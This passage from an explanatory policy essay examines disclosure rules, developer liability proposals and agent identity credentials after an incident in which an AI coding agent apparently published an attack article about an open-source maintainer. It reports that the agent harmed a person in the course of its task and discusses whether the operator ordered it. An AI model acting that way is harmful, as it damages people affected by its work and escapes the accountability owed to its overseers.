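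The rule doesn't cover many ordinary uses of coding agents, such as code completion or assistants available only to professional developers who obviously know they are using AI. If Ana properly reviews Claude Code's work and sends it to a maintainer herself, the maintainer is dealing with Ana, so the agent doesn't have to disclose anything. But if the agent answers the maintainer's questions from her account without her reading the answers, it probably does have to disclose that it is an AI.

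Providers that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement.

The US Copyright Office's guidance on identifying the human-written parts of a work partly generated by AI, mentioned earlier, applies only when someone registers the work. Authors have copyright without registering, and most open-source contributors probably never register their code, so the guidance doesn't require them to label ordinary commits.

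### Could the victim sue the developer?

If nobody can find the operator, a victim might want to claim against the model's developer. The EU had planned specific rules on AI liability, but the Commission withdrew the proposed directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers disagree about whether to bring such rules back. For now, victims have to rely on more general laws.

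Members of the US Congress have made two similar proposals, neither of which is law. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rank it among the strongest AI bills so far.

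Under a law like the SAFE AI Act, someone in Shambaugh's position might have a claim against the developer even if the operator stayed anonymous. But they would have to show which developer's model wrote the article, and this operator had used several. They might also have to show that the action was unintended. Shambaugh thought there was a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack. If the operator ordered it, the developer could argue that the model had done what its user wanted. Such a law would therefore make it more important to have records of which model was used and what instructions it was given.

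### Identifiers for agents

After the attack, Shambaugh called for rules that would identify agents and link them to their owners, and for platforms to enforce those rules. The European Commission suggests in its guidelines that an electronic credential, stored in an EU Digital Identity Wallet or a proposed version for businesses, could verify an agent's identity and permissions.

On a site like GitHub, such a system might work in four steps:

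1. Ana proves her identity to a trusted issuer.
2. She gives her agent a credential stating that it acts for her and may open pull requests.
3. The site checks the credential when the agent logs in, and labels its contributions as an agent's.
4. If the agent causes harm, the site or the issuer can find Ana, and she can cancel the credential.

The label could show Ana's name or only that a verified person is behind the agent. Showing the name would help maintainers most, but it would expose developers who use pseudonyms because they fear harassment, their employer or their government. An identifier that stayed the same across projects would also let anyone collect all of an agent's work and learn a lot about its operator. Shambaugh's decision to withhold clues about the matplotlib operator shows that even a victim may see a danger in naming someone.

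If only the issuer had Ana's name, she would be protected from the public. But hackers might steal the issuer's list of who runs which agents, and governments might demand it. A maintainer would also have to trust that the issuer had checked Ana's identity properly and would release it when there was a good reason.

Evasion is harder to solve because the system covers only agents that present a credential. An operator who wants to avoid responsibility can give an agent an ordinary account instead. To prevent this, the site would have to verify the identity of every contributor, including people who have never used an agent. That would end anonymous contribution to open-source projects on the site, which is a lot to give up to catch a minority of operators. Even then, a verified person could let an agent use their account.

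A reader of Shambaugh's blog proposed charging agents the equivalent of $100 in Bitcoin for each submission, so that careless operators would pay without anyone having to identify them. The charge would depend just as much on agents disclosing that they are agents.

Identifiers could be more useful if projects required them only for certain privileges, such as letting an agent submit many pull requests or publish a release. Operators would then have a reason to register, while a person sending a small fix could stay anonymous. But a credential would show only that the operator had authorised the agent. An investigator would still need the session log to find out whether the operator had also told it to take the harmful action.
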